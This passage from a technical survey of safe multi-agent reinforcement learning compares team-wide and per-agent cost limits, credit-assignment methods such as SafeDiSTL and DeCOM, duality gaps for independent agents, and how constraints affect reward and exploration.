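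Splitting a team limit among robots is harder when the team's cost is not the sum of the robots' costs. If two robots collide, the team has had one collision, but each robot has been in one. Suppose the team limit at the narrow passage is 0.1 collisions per crossing, and the designer gives each robot a limit of 0.05. If both robots count every collision, the team is limited to 0.05 collisions per crossing, half of what the team limit allowed.

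### Whose action should change?

A limit on the whole team doesn't have to be divided among the agents, but it makes learning harder. When A and B collide, both receive the same cost, which doesn't show whose action should change.

Kushwaha and colleagues suggest assigning each agent a cost based on how much its own action raised the team's risk, and they regard a general solution as an open problem. At the passage, this rule assigns the full collision cost to both robots, because either could have prevented the collision by waiting. If both respond by waiting, the team earns no reward. B should wait, but only because its load is worth less, and the collision cost doesn't depend on what the loads are worth. The agents therefore have to weigh cost against reward to determine which of them should wait.

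The rule is more useful when some agents have more influence than others. If three robots push a package into an obstacle and one of them is barely touching the package, changing that robot's action would have done little to prevent the collision.

### Team limits and a bonus for new observations

Aydeniz and colleagues study team limits in theory and in simulation. Their theoretical result is the bound behind MACPO with the team's cost in place of an agent's own. When the team moves from joint policy $\pi$ to $\bar\pi$, they claim, the cost rises by at most the same kind of distance penalty plus, for any agent $i$, the surrogate

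$$\mathbb{E}_{a^i \sim \bar\pi^i,\; \mathbf{a}^{-i} \sim \pi^{-i}}\big[A_c(s, \mathbf{a})\big].$$

Here $A_c$ is the advantage for the team's cost, and $\mathbf{a}^{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone except $i$.

The bound is false as stated, because the surrogate changes only agent $i$'s policy and leaves its teammates on their old ones. The passage is a one-step task, so $\gamma$ can be 0, which removes the penalty. In the earlier example, both robots raised their rates of entry at once and collided on 18% of crossings, but the bound for $i$ = A is at most 9%. A second term for B, measured against A's new policy, would add the other nine percentage points. The bound still fails with a larger $\gamma$ when changes are small, because the penalty shrinks with the square of the change, while the extra collisions shrink only in proportion to it.

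This does not affect the experiments, which use a version of MAPPO-Lagrangian rather than the bound itself. Under individual limits, each agent has its own multiplier and estimates its cost from local information. Agents with a team limit share one multiplier and a cost estimate based on all agents' information.

The other part of the method, E2C, is an exploration bonus. Constraints can make agents so cautious that they never discover how to cooperate. Many algorithms encourage exploration by rewarding random actions, but a random action near a teammate can cause a collision. E2C instead rewards new observations, which an agent can seek out with deliberate actions. In its simplest form, the bonus is 1 divided by the number of times the agent has made the observation in that episode, so the fourth time gives a bonus of 1/4. For more complex observations, the bonus is $\log(1 + D)$, where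 $D$ is the distance to the $k$-th most similar observation in the episode, with $k$ set to 5 or 10.

The main test is a simulated exploration task for 6, 8 or 10 rovers. Several rovers must observe a point of interest at the same time, and the team receives its reward only at the end of the episode. Collisions incur a cost. Across ten runs per method, E2C with either kind of limit earned about as much reward as unconstrained MAPPO and incurred about half the cost. Aydeniz and colleagues report this as a reduction of up to 50% in unsafe behaviour. The comparison is between constrained and unconstrained agents, so it does not show that team limits are safer than individual ones. The cost limits were also loose, between 20 and 75 per episode of at most 80 steps.

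A separate test with six rovers supports the choice of bonus. Under a strict limit of 2, agents rewarded for random actions earned the least, because they kept breaking the limit and the multipliers kept rising. Agents with no bonus had slightly lower costs than E2C but earned much less reward.

Rovers earned more reward under team limits than under individual ones as their number grew, including in the hardest setting, where ten rovers had to observe each point in groups of four. In three smaller tasks, where three cooperating agents faced one adversary, the choice of limit made little difference overall. The two kinds of limit could not be compared in two further tasks, where several agents moved the joints of one simulated robot, because the agents share one body and therefore one cost.

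The result for large rover teams is the best direct evidence for team limits, but the two versions differed in more than whether the limit applied to the team or to each rover. The team version also estimated costs with more information. In the individual version, each rover's limit was an equal share of the team limit. If every rover in a collision records a cost, as at the passage, these shares allow only about half as many collisions as the team limit does. The individual version may therefore have earned less because its constraint was stricter.

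### A separate correction for costs

Yang and colleagues' DeCOM also constrains the team, by limiting the average cost per agent. The corridor plan of 8 and 2 minutes averages 5 minutes per agent, so it meets this limit even though the equal split forbids it.

DeCOM divides each agent's policy in two. A base policy proposes an action $b_i$ and sends it to the agent's neighbours. A second policy $g_i$ then corrects the proposal, using the agent's observation $o_i$ and the neighbours' proposals $b_{N_i}$:

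$$a_i = b_i + \eta\, g_i(o_i,\, b_i,\, b_{N_i}),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the correction. Training adjusts the base policies to raise the reward, and the corrections to reduce whichever cost exceeds its limit by most. When the team meets every limit, the corrections stop changing.

This also partly solves the credit problem. A neural network estimates the team's cost from all the agents' actions, and the training program calculates how that estimate would change with each agent's correction. The program makes only small adjustments to an agent whose correction has little effect on the estimate. The method depends on the estimate being accurate, and the agents have to exchange proposals at every step, even after training.

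Yang and colleagues prove that splitting the policy does not lower the best return the team can achieve, and that the correction step converges under certain conditions. They have only experimental evidence that the full algorithm converges.

Their largest experiment simulates 500 ride-hailing vehicles in Chengdu, using about a million real orders. The cost limits were 90 for the mismatch between vehicles and demand, and 60 for unfairness in drivers' incomes. DeCOM's costs were 89.1 and 63.0, compared with 100.3 and 74.6 for unconstrained agents, and it earned slightly more revenue. Yang and colleagues write that it satisfied both constraints, but 63.0 is over the limit for unfairness.

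Sharing proposals helped here. A version of DeCOM that based each agent's correction only on its own observation reached 97.3 and 70.4, missing both limits. In a smaller game, where agents had to stay out of unsafe zones, the same version met every limit and earned more reward than full DeCOM, since an agent can see a zone without help. Every method tested failed on two other tasks, one with a limit on unfairness and one with a limit on the cost of turning sensors.

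### Unequal shares of the blame

SafeDiSTL, by Zheng and colleagues, assigns credit more directly. It keeps one cost and one limit for the team, but gives each agent a different share of the cost during learning. It derives these shares from a differentiable simulator.

The safety rule is written in signal temporal logic, which gives each episode a robustness score, the margin by which the team kept or broke the rule. For "the package never comes too close to an obstacle", this is the smallest clearance in the episode. The team's cost is the size of the worst violation, so a step adds to the cost only if its violation is the largest so far. If the package intrudes on the required clearance by 2, then 1, then 5 centimetres, the three steps add 2, 0 and 3. The costs are not discounted, so a late violation counts as much as an early one.

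The program then calculates how strongly each agent's action at time $t$ affected the robustness of the whole episode, including delayed effects. Writing $\tilde\rho$ for a smoothed version of the robustness and $\Delta c_t$ for the cost added at that step, agent $i$ of $N$ is charged

$$\tilde c_{i,t} = N\, \Delta c_t\, \frac{z_{i,t}}{\sum_j z_{j,t}}, \qquad z_{i,t} = \Big\lVert \frac{\partial \tilde\rho}{\partial a_{i,t}} \Big\rVert.$$

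Suppose the third step adds 3 to the team's cost, and the three robots' influences are in the ratio 6:3:1. The robots are assigned costs of 5.4, 2.7 and 0.9, which average 3, so the assignment preserves the team's cost. Each robot learns from its own assigned cost, while the Lagrange multiplier depends on the team's total cost.

The formula measures the size of an agent's influence but not its direction, so a robot that pushes hard to keep the package away from an obstacle is assigned a large cost if the package hits the obstacle anyway. Zheng and colleagues leave accounting for direction to future work. They also acknowledge that learning from these individual costs does not, on average, give the same policy updates as learning from the team's cost.

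Zheng and colleagues tested SafeDiSTL in five scenarios with six random seeds each. Three are versions of the package task, with one, two or three obstacles. In the fourth, four agents travel through two barriers of obstacles while staying close enough to communicate. The fifth is the city-centre traffic task, in which each of six districts controls how much traffic it sends into the centre. The baselines were unconstrained MAPPO, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. They also tested a version of their own method that assigns all agents equal responsibility for the team constraint. Safe success means reaching the goal without breaking the team constraint at any point.

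| | SafeDiSTL | Equal charges | MAPPO-Lagrangian | MACPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One obstacle, safe success (%)** | 35.6 | 0.2 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 8.8 |
| **Two obstacles, safe success (%)** | 16.2 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| **Three obstacles, safe success (%)** | 3.5 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| **Staying connected, safe success (%)** | 43.9 | 2.6 | 32.8 | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| **Traffic, trips completed (% of MAPPO)** | 71.4 | 78.6 | 42.5 | 47.6 | 100 |

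SafeDiSTL had the highest safe success in all four tasks with a goal. In the traffic task, it cut the time above capacity to 0.3% of MAPPO's and completed far more trips than either constrained baseline.

On the transport task, even the best method performs poorly in absolute terms. With one obstacle, it fails nearly two times in three, and 18% of its episodes break the clearance rule. With three obstacles, 83% do. Some of these violations may be near misses, since the rule requires 2 centimetres of clearance, but no operator could accept such rates on a real site. Better credit assignment evidently helps with one obstacle, but it does not make a hard cooperative task safe. With three obstacles, SafeDiSTL's lead of 1.3 percentage points over MAPPO-Lagrangian is smaller than the variation between its own training runs. The task is also difficult without the constraint, as unconstrained MAPPO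 reached the goal in only 18% of the three-obstacle episodes.

Comparison with the equal-charge version tests the idea better because that version uses the same cost and multiplier rule. With one obstacle, unequal charges raised safe success from 0.2% to 35.6%. Agents charged equally hardly ever reached the goal, which fits Zheng and colleagues' explanation that equal blame leads to deadlock. With three obstacles, the equally charged agents kept the clearance rule in 62% of episodes, compared with 17% for SafeDiSTL, but never reached the goal.

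In the traffic task, equal charges worked about as well as unequal ones. They allowed 10% more trips but raised time above capacity from 0.3% to 0.5% of MAPPO's. This is probably because every district adds vehicles to the same centre, so dividing responsibility equally is roughly correct.

Charging every agent equally cannot explain all the failures, though. MAPPO-Lagrangian also gives every agent the same cost signal, yet it reached 32.8% in the task of staying connected, compared with 2.6% for the equal-charge version. The two differ in several other ways, such as MAPPO-Lagrangian's training a separate network for each agent and counting violations at every step. Some of SafeDiSTL's advantage over equal charges may therefore depend on the rest of the algorithm's setup.

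The method also needs a simulator that gives usable derivatives, which are hard to get when objects make and break contact. Zheng and colleagues suggest estimating the derivatives by changing each action slightly and rerunning the simulator, though this takes more computation. They have not yet tried SafeDiSTL on real robots.

### The case for individual limits

Individual limits have practical advantages that these experiments do not measure. If a robot exceeds its own limit, the operator knows which robot to inspect. A robot can often check its own cost with its own sensors, while checking a team total requires data from the whole team. Aydeniz and colleagues concede that individual limits scale better, because the information needed to estimate each agent's cost does not grow with the team.

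A team limit also allows one agent to use the entire budget. This is harmless when the budget limits minutes in a corridor, but not when it limits danger to each vehicle's passengers, because one passenger's safety does not make up for another's danger. SafeDiSTL can therefore keep individual constraints alongside the team's. Each has its own budget and multiplier, so a robot's own constraint to avoid obstacles still applies however the agents divide responsibility for the package.

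Some arrangements are intermediate. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a method where each agent considers only the agents within a few links of it in a communication network, which avoids collecting data from every agent. Contracts between shields give each agent its own obligation while still guaranteeing that the team follows a rule.

An experiment to decide between the two kinds of limit would use the same learning algorithm, information and method of counting collisions for both. It would compare a team limit with an equal split, the best fixed split found by search, and a split that a market adjusts during training. Each version would need to run with equal and with unequal charges, to separate the effect of the limit from that of credit assignment. The tasks should include one where the agents' needs differ as in the corridor, one where those needs change between episodes, and one with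 a shared payload. Since a stricter limit usually lowers reward, rewards should be compared between teams with the same actual cost.

If the best fixed split earned as much reward as the team limit, the problem would be the equal shares, and individual limits would be preferable because they are easier to check. A team limit would be worth the extra difficulty if it still earned more than the best fixed split when needs changed between episodes. For the payload, the experiment would first have to define each robot's own cost, which already means assigning blame among the robots.

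## Whether pricing violations leads independent agents to a safe optimum

Most of these algorithms use a Lagrange multiplier to enforce a budget, whether it belongs to the whole team or to one robot. They adjust the penalty for violations until, ideally, the policy with the highest penalized return is also the best policy within the budget. This works under mild conditions for a single agent, but it can fail for agents that act independently, despite some published theorems to the contrary.

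### The loop for one agent

Researchers call the pricing approach the primal-dual method. In its basic form it is a loop that starts from prices of zero, finds the best policy at the current prices, adjusts the prices to what that policy costs, and repeats. Let $J_k$ be the expected total of cost $k$, $d_k$ its limit and $\lambda_k$ its price. The value of the best policy at the current prices is

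$$D(\lambda) = \max_\pi \Big[ J(\pi) - \sum_k \lambda_k \big(J_k(\pi) - d_k\big) \Big].$$

The multipliers $\lambda$ never penalise a policy that stays within every limit, because any unused budget counts in its favour. So $D(\lambda)$ is never below the best return within the limits. The loop adjusts $\lambda$ to bring $D(\lambda)$ towards its lowest possible value, called the dual value. The duality gap is the dual value minus the best return within the limits.

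For the delivery robot with its budget of 0.25, the right price was 4. Near that price, the loop keeps switching between the fast and slow routes. Each fast trip exceeds the budget by 0.75 and each slow trip is 0.25 under it, so the price holds steady only if the loop chooses the fast route a quarter of the time. Always taking the same route is not the best policy, but the robot can match the average of the loop's choices by taking the fast route at random on a quarter of its trips.

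Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that one agent can always do this. Their proof describes a policy by its occupation measure, the discounted frequency with which each pair of state and action occurs:

$$\nu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\, \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

The return and the costs are linear in these frequencies. The set of achievable frequencies is also convex, so if you mix the frequencies of any two policies in any proportion, some single policy has exactly the resulting frequencies. Relaxing a limit therefore brings diminishing gains. For example, if a budget of 0 allows a return of 6 and a budget of 1 allows 10, a budget of 0.25 must allow at least 7. If some policy also keeps its costs strictly below every limit (Slater's condition), the duality gap is zero.

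Representing policies with neural networks changes little. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can imitate any policy to within $\epsilon$ in every state, its state-action frequencies differ from that policy's by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in total.

### Two robots and two doors

In an invented example of what goes wrong with a team, two robots each leave a room by the left or right door, without seeing the other's choice. The game ends after this one choice. The team earns 1 if both robots choose the same door and 0 otherwise. They may both choose the left door in at most half of games, and both choose the right door in at most half.

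If the robots see the same coin flip, they can both go left on heads and right on tails. They then earn a reward of 1 every time and meet both limits exactly.

Without a shared coin, A goes left with probability $p$ and B with probability $q$. They have to solve

$$\max_{p,q}\; pq + (1-p)(1-q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad pq \le \tfrac12, \quad (1-p)(1-q) \le \tfrac12.$$

The robots do best when they use up one of the limits. If they use up the left door's limit, then $pq = \tfrac12$ and the reward simplifies to $2 - (p+q)$, which is highest at $p = q = 1/\sqrt2$. Each robot then goes left about 71% of the time, and the team earns $2-\sqrt2 \approx 0.586$. The robots choose different doors about 41% of the time.

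With prices $\lambda_L$ and $\lambda_R$ on joint use of the two doors, the team's best response is to send both robots through the cheaper door, or through different doors if both prices exceed 1. This gives

$$D(\lambda) = \max\{1-\lambda_L,\; 1-\lambda_R,\; 0\} + \tfrac12(\lambda_L + \lambda_R).$$

The lowest value is 1, which the loop reaches whenever the two prices are equal and no higher than 1. The duality gap is therefore $\sqrt2 - 1 \approx 0.414$.

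The loop's target is a reward of 1, but it never finds an acceptable policy. When both prices are zero, the doors are equally good, so suppose the loop first sends both robots left. The left door's price rises, so the loop sends both robots right. The right door's price then rises, and the loop keeps switching between the doors forever. Every policy it produces uses one door all the time, which is twice the limit.

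Practical algorithms, which change the policy and the prices a little at a time instead of finding the best policy at each price, don't settle on the best independent policy here. At a price of 0.586 for the left door and zero for the right, neither robot can gain by departing from that policy on its own. But if both drift slightly towards the left door, going left becomes more attractive to each of them, and they drift further. The price then rises and reverses the drift, but a linear approximation of the two updates shows that the swings grow, however fast the price changes. Adding a penalty on the square of the excess, with a large enough weight, would remove this instability in the door game, but the team would still earn at most 0.586.

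### Why independence opens a gap

Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to the set of achievable frequencies. In their setting, every agent sees the full state and chooses its own action from that state alone. The frequencies of such a team must satisfy an extra equation for every agent $m$, state $s$ and joint action $\mathbf{a}$:

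$$\nu(s,\mathbf{a})\;\nu(s) = \nu(s, a^{m})\;\nu(s, \mathbf{a}^{-m}).$$

Here $\nu(s)$ is the frequency of the state, $\nu(s,a^m)$ is the frequency of agent $m$'s action in it, and $\nu(s,\mathbf{a}^{-m})$ is the frequency of the other agents' actions in it. The equation means that the agents' choices are statistically independent. "Both left" and "both right" each satisfy it. Their even mixture, the shared coin, does not, because it sends both robots left half the time, and two independent robots that each go left half the time both go left only a quarter of the time. The set of achievable frequencies is therefore not convex, and the single-agent proof does not apply.

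The equations are quadratic, which also makes the problem harder to solve. With one agent, the constrained problem is a linear programme. With several agents and no constraints, some deterministic policy is always optimal, and standard methods find it. Chen and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm for problems with both constraints and independent agents, and they cite an argument that problems with such quadratic equations are probably NP-complete.

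Their proof that the gap can be positive also shows what the gap measures. At fixed prices, the team faces an ordinary cooperative problem, which has a deterministic solution. A deterministic policy requires no shared randomness, so $D(\lambda)$ is the same whether or not the agents can correlate their choices. If they can, the team is in effect a single agent, for which the gap is zero. The dual value is therefore the return of the best joint policy, and the gap is how much higher the team's return would be if its members could randomise together.

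Chen and colleagues' Example 1 is a close relative of the door game. Two agents repeatedly choose 0 or 1 in a single state, with $\gamma = \tfrac12$, and earn 1 at each step where their choices match. One safety score counts the steps where both choose 0 and another those where both choose 1. The discounted total of each score must reach at least $\tfrac18$. If the agents choose 0 with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the problem is

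$$\max_{p,q}\; 2pq + 2(1-p)(1-q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 2pq \ge \tfrac18, \quad 2(1-p)(1-q) \ge \tfrac18.$$

The best independent policies are $p = q = \tfrac14$ and $p = q = \tfrac34$, each with a return of $\tfrac54$. The dual value is 2, so the gap is $\tfrac34$.

A gap appears when every optimal joint policy requires several agents to switch together. In the narrow passage with a budget of 0.1 collisions, only B randomises in the best policy, so the robots have nothing to correlate and the gap is zero.

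The gap can also be much larger than in these examples. Suppose the room has 100 doors and the robots may use any one door together at most 1% of the time. With a shared random number, they can still earn 1. Independent robots can earn at most 0.1, which they can reach by each picking uniformly at random from the same ten doors.

### How far the loop can miss

Chen and colleagues also analyse the loop when there is a gap $\Delta$. According to them, earlier convergence proofs by Lu and colleagues (2021) and Ying and colleagues (2023) show only that the algorithm approaches a point where the gradient vanishes, which need not be safe or optimal. Their own theorem covers both safety and return. It caps each of the $K$ prices at $\lambda_k^{\max}$, runs the loop for $T$ rounds and picks one round's policy at random. Writing $v_k$ for the amount by which this policy breaks constraint $k$, or zero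 if it does not, they claim

$$\sum_{k} \lambda_k^{\max}\, \mathbb{E}[v_k] \;\le\; \frac{22}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{K}{2T}\sum_{k} (\lambda_k^{\max})^2} \;+\; 2\Delta.$$

Only the first term on the right shrinks as the loop runs. The shortfall in return has a similar bound without the $2\Delta$, since a policy that breaks its limits can easily match the return of one that keeps them.

Example 1 shows that this bound on violations is too low. If both agents flip fair coins, they exceed each requirement by $\tfrac38$, and with this margin the formula for the price cap gives 14.67. Every policy that the loop produces misses one requirement by $\tfrac18$. The left-hand side therefore stays at $14.67/8 \approx 1.83$ however long the loop runs, while the right-hand side falls to 1.5.

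The mistake is in the last step of the proof. The argument compares the loop's prices with one fixed set of alternative prices, but then chooses a different set for each round. With a fixed set, it bounds only the violation of the average policy, in which unused budget in one round offsets excess use of the left door in another. The bound on that average does not need the $2\Delta$, because averaging over rounds produces a joint policy and joint policies have no gap. Chen and colleagues' broader conclusion that the loop may end on a policy that breaks its limits does not depend on the faulty step.

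### Updating without prices

Chen and colleagues propose a primal method, which changes the policies directly and uses no prices. At each iteration, the program checks the safety requirements in random order. If the team misses one by more than a set tolerance, every agent changes its policy to improve that score. If the team misses none, every agent changes its policy to raise the reward. The update for agent $m$ is

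$$\pi^{m}_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi^{m}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\big(\alpha\, Q^{m}(s,a)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $Q^m(s,a)$ is the expected total of the chosen score or reward if agent $m$ takes action $a$ while its teammates follow their current policies. The agents remain independent throughout, so the duality gap plays no role.

A different error takes its place. Each agent judges its own action as if its teammates' policies stayed fixed, so the method works well only if the effect of a joint action is close to the sum of the individual effects. The advantage gap $\zeta$ is the largest difference between the two:

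$$\zeta = \sup_{s,\mathbf{a},\pi}\Big|A(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_m A^{m}(s,a^{m})\Big|.$$

Chen and colleagues prove an upper bound on the violation that shrinks towards $2\zeta/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\zeta$ is the largest value across the constraints. The return has an error of the same form.

This guarantee is weakest for team constraints. At the passage, the probability of a collision is $pq$ and the advantage gap $\zeta$ is 1. The theorem therefore bounds the violation at 2, although the probability of a collision cannot exceed 1. The factor multiplying $\zeta$ grows with the length of the task. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 20,000, while the total score is at most 100, so the guarantee rules nothing out unless $\zeta$ is below 0.005. The gap is zero only if the effects of the agents' actions add up exactly, which they do not for collisions.

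The primal method can still succeed where the theorem gives no guarantee. In Example 1, Chen and colleagues prove that the pricing loop breaks a requirement in every round, while the primal method reaches a feasible policy close to the best one, $p = q = \tfrac14$. The proof requires small steps, a slightly tightened safety requirement and a starting policy in a limited region around the solution. In simulations from five such starting points, the primal method became feasible within about 2,500 iterations, while the pricing loop alternated between both agents choosing 0 and both choosing 1.

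Example 2 reverses the result. The team earns 1 only when both agents choose 0, and the single safety score is higher when their choices match. Both choosing 0 is best for both reward and safety, so the pricing loop finds this solution in its first round. The primal method fails if the agents start with $p + q = 1$. If A leans towards 0 and B leans equally towards 1, each moves towards the other's preference until both choose 0 and 1 with equal probability. Their choices then match only half the time, below the required 90%.

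This starting condition includes the most common starting policy in practice, where every action is equally likely. Sampling noise would soon break the tie, though not always in the right direction. If both agents come to favour 1, they end up choosing it nearly always, which is safe but earns almost nothing. To switch to 0, both would have to change at once, as with the poor equilibrium at the passage.

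### Two theorems that claim no gap

Two 2023 papers by Khan and Subramanian reach the opposite conclusion. *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents* claims that the duality gap is zero for cooperative teams under partial observation, with each agent randomising "independently of all other agents (no common randomness)". The longer *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* repeats the theorem and uses it to justify a primal-dual algorithm with centralised training.

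The conflict arises partly because Chen and colleagues' agents respond only to the current state, while Khan and Subramanian's can also use the time and everything they have observed. Using the time is enough to close the gap in Example 1, because it lets the agents coordinate without a shared coin. If both agents choose 0 at the first step and 1 at every later step, their choices always match and the return is 2. With $\gamma = \tfrac12$, the first step carries half the total weight, so each safety score is 1, well above the required $\tfrac18$.

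The robots in the door game have no time to alternate, and the game meets all the assumptions of the 2023 theorems. It has finitely many actions and observations, its costs are bounded, and the robots can stay well within both limits by choosing different doors. The theorems cover tasks that never end, but the game becomes one if the robots then stay in a state where all rewards and costs are zero. The theorems therefore imply a gap of zero, but the gap is 0.414, so the theorems are false as stated.

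The proof lets each agent choose one of its policies at random, independently of the others, and wrongly treats the resulting set of joint policies as convex. An even mixture of "both left" and "both right" requires the robots to share a coin flip, so it lies outside that set. Averaging each agent's probabilities separately stays inside the set, but the reward then no longer has the shape that the proof requires. If the robots average "both left" and "both right" this way, they flip separate coins and earn $\tfrac12$ on average, although either original policy earns 1.

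The same researchers, Khan and Subramanian (2025), agree with Chen and colleagues in *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies*. They write that past results show joint randomisation to be "in general necessary" for strong duality, meaning a gap of zero.

Khan and Subramanian had already noted in their longer 2023 paper that, even at the right prices, the policy an algorithm finds may break the constraints, because several policies score equally well and only some mixture of them satisfies the constraints. They expected this to matter little during learning, since the algorithm keeps adjusting the prices. In the door game, however, those adjustments make the loop alternate forever.

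### Settling for an equilibrium

Alatur and colleagues (2023) found a positive gap in a broader class, constrained Markov potential games. In a potential game, each agent has its own reward, but a single function measures how much any agent gains by changing its policy. A cooperative game is the special case where that function is the shared return. Chen and colleagues note that the result also holds for cooperative games.

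Researchers working on potential games often aim for an equilibrium instead of the best policy for the team. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) describes one such method, in which independent agents approach a constrained Nash equilibrium through proximal-point updates, which keep each new solution close to the last. A constrained Nash equilibrium is the same kind of solution as the generalised Nash equilibrium of the state-wise methods, where no agent can improve the outcome by safely changing only its own policy.

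The door game has several such equilibria. One is the best independent policy, with a reward of 0.586. In another, A always goes left and B goes left half the time. The team's reward is then only 0.5, but neither robot can safely raise it alone. Learning an equilibrium avoids the endless alternation of the pricing loop, but the team may get less reward than the best independent policy would give, and it still misses the extra reward that a shared coin would provide.

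In *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*, Kahe and Kebriaei (2024) price violations but accept that the agents may not reach the best policy. The agents minimise a shared cost under limits on the whole team, without a central trainer. Every agent needs the same prices, so each keeps its own estimate, and the algorithm brings the estimates into agreement. Kahe and Kebriaei prove that the estimates come to agree and that the algorithm converges to an equilibrium, and they analyse how far this equilibrium may be from the best policy. Agreement on the prices does not close that gap, because in the door game no pair of prices would make the best independent policy the team's best response.

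### Sharing a coin

On a real task, the size of the gap depends on how much the robots need to switch behaviour together. If the team can use up its budget by changing one robot's behaviour, as at the passage, that robot can randomise alone. The gap is likely to matter more when a convoy has to divide its trips between two roads, or when several robots carry a payload along one of two corridors. On long tasks, the team can often do without a shared coin by switching at agreed times or when something happens that every robot sees.

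The gap is also unlikely to explain much of the disappointing performance on the benchmarks described so far. Poor estimates and badly adjusted prices are more probable causes, because a team that leaves most of its budget unused, as in Gu and colleagues' half-cheetah task, is not limited by how precisely it can divide that budget.

Where the gap does matter, shared randomness removes it, because it lets the team mix whole policies in any proportion. The pricing loop already produces the policies to mix. In the door game, it alternates between "both left" and "both right". If the robots store both policies and flip a shared coin before each episode to pick one, they earn 1 and meet both limits. With $K$ constraints, a mixture of at most $K+1$ deterministic policies is enough.

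The robots don't need to communicate during the episode. Khan and Subramanian's 2025 paper proves that if the set of possible observations is finite, one joint random draw at the start can produce the same behaviour as a coordinator that randomises repeatedly using the information all agents share. An operator could therefore load the same random seed into every robot beforehand.

This remedy applies to budgets on expected cost. If unsafe joint actions are instead banned at every step and all agents see the full state, the agents do not need a coin, because the best safe policy can be deterministic. With a budget, the shared coin meets the limits only on average, and the robots must stay synchronised. If one of the two robots at the passage misses a draw, their coins are in effect independent, and they can crash again.

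## What constraints cost in reward, exploration and computation

Under constraints, agents that act independently lose reward even when they have learned everything else perfectly. A shared random signal, such as a coin flip they all observe, recovers this reward. Constraints can also reduce a team's reward during training, because a penalty that suits trained agents can stop untrained ones from practising.

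### Learning to stand still

In a hypothetical example, two robots must work together to lift a crate. Early in training, a joint attempt succeeds 30% of the time and earns a reward of 10. Any attempt, joint or solo, causes a collision half the time. With a penalty of 2 per collision, the average reward is 2 for a joint attempt, −1 for a solo attempt and 0 for standing still. A single controller for both robots would therefore keep practising, and collisions would become rarer as the robots improved.

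Robots that learn separately may give up instead. If B tries with probability $q$, the team gets $2q - (1-q)$ on average when A tries and $-q$ when A stands still. Trying is better for A only if

$$2q - (1-q) > -q, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q > \tfrac14.$$

If each robot starts by trying one time in five, both learn to try less often, and soon neither moves. The collisions stop, so the penalty for collisions falls, unless the limit is zero. With no penalty, trying would be worth $3q$ to A, but $q$ is now close to zero and the robots have almost no joint attempts to learn from.

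This fits several results described earlier, such as the robots that gave up on their targets when ElSayed-Aly and colleagues raised the collision penalty. Du, Gou and Cai (2025) found a similar effect in *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System*, where they trained agents to reach goals without colliding. For the methods that used penalties, they set the collision penalty at half the reward for reaching a goal. Larger penalties did not make the agents safer, and the rewards no longer converged. Their own method, SS-MARL, uses a cost limit instead. With a limit of 1 per agent rather than 6, reward rose more slowly and the agents took longer but safer routes.

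It is difficult to say how much a constraint reduces reward in the end. *Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared its method, MAFOCOPS, with unconstrained HAPPO on four simulated walking tasks. On average, MAFOCOPS earned about 85% of HAPPO's reward and incurred a tenth of its safety cost. The share of reward ranged from 67% on the half-cheetah to 96% on the ant. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because HAPPO can earn reward by breaking the limits. Separating the unavoidable loss from over-caution would require knowing the best return possible within the limits, which these experiments do not establish.

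### Warning teammates of danger

In *Co2PO* (February 2026), Shrenik Patel and Christine Truong argue that many safety failures in cooperative teams come from poor coordination, and that a penalty responds only after the damage is done. Their agents warn each other beforehand. At every step:

1. Each agent estimates, from its own observation, the probability that its cost will exceed a threshold within the next few steps.
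2. If the probability is high enough, the agent posts a message on a shared blackboard. The message contains a summary of its state, a learned description of its intentions, a signal for giving way, and the estimated probability.
3. Each agent reads up to three messages from teammates whose states most resemble its own, and chooses an action.

The program adjusts the cut-off for posting so that agents post about 5% of the time. An ordinary Lagrange multiplier enforces the cost budget, which was 25 per episode in the experiments.

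Patel and Truong tested Co2PO on seven simulated tasks with three random seeds. The table covers the four tasks in which the agents move the joints of one running robot. The first two rows are averages, and the last gives the range across tasks.

| | Co2PO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | MACPO | HAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Best return within the budget** | 1,709 | 1,593 | 738 | 1,023 |
| **Cost at the end of training** | 12.3 | 1.5 | 6.9 | 536 |
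| **Highest cost during training** | 126–154 | 3–4 | 0–27 | 494–838 |

Co2PO's return is about 7% higher than MAPPO-Lagrangian's, and the messages its agents post on a shared blackboard seem to explain the gain better than the methods' different settings do. Co2PO started with a much lower weight on cost and a learning rate over five times as high, but without the blackboard its best return fell from 2,054 to 1,907 on one task and from 1,468 to 1,365 on another, nearly the same as MAPPO-Lagrangian's 1,904 and 1,374. Posting at every step was no better than having no blackboard, so selective posting matters.

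The gain came with many violations during training. Co2PO's cost peaked at five to six times the budget in the results for individual tasks, and the average peak given in the main text is higher, at 231. Co2PO took between 1.6 and 2.8 million of its 3 million training steps to reach the budget, although Patel and Truong describe the violations as confined to early training. MAPPO-Lagrangian was within the budget at the first evaluation.

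The other three tasks, in which ant-like robots move to goals in a shared space, provide little evidence about safety. On two of them, no method met the cost budget. On the third, no method incurred any cost, so the constraint had no effect, and unconstrained HAPPO earned the highest reward. The evidence for safer coordination therefore comes from tasks where the agents jointly control one body rather than separate robots that could collide.

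### Safety during training or only afterwards

Patel and Truong aim for policies that are safe once deployed, and they acknowledge that Co2PO's violations during training may be unacceptable in some real systems. In a simulator, a collision only requires a reset, and it is useful because a network that estimates danger needs examples of it. Enforcing safety throughout simulated training would slow the agents down without protecting anyone.

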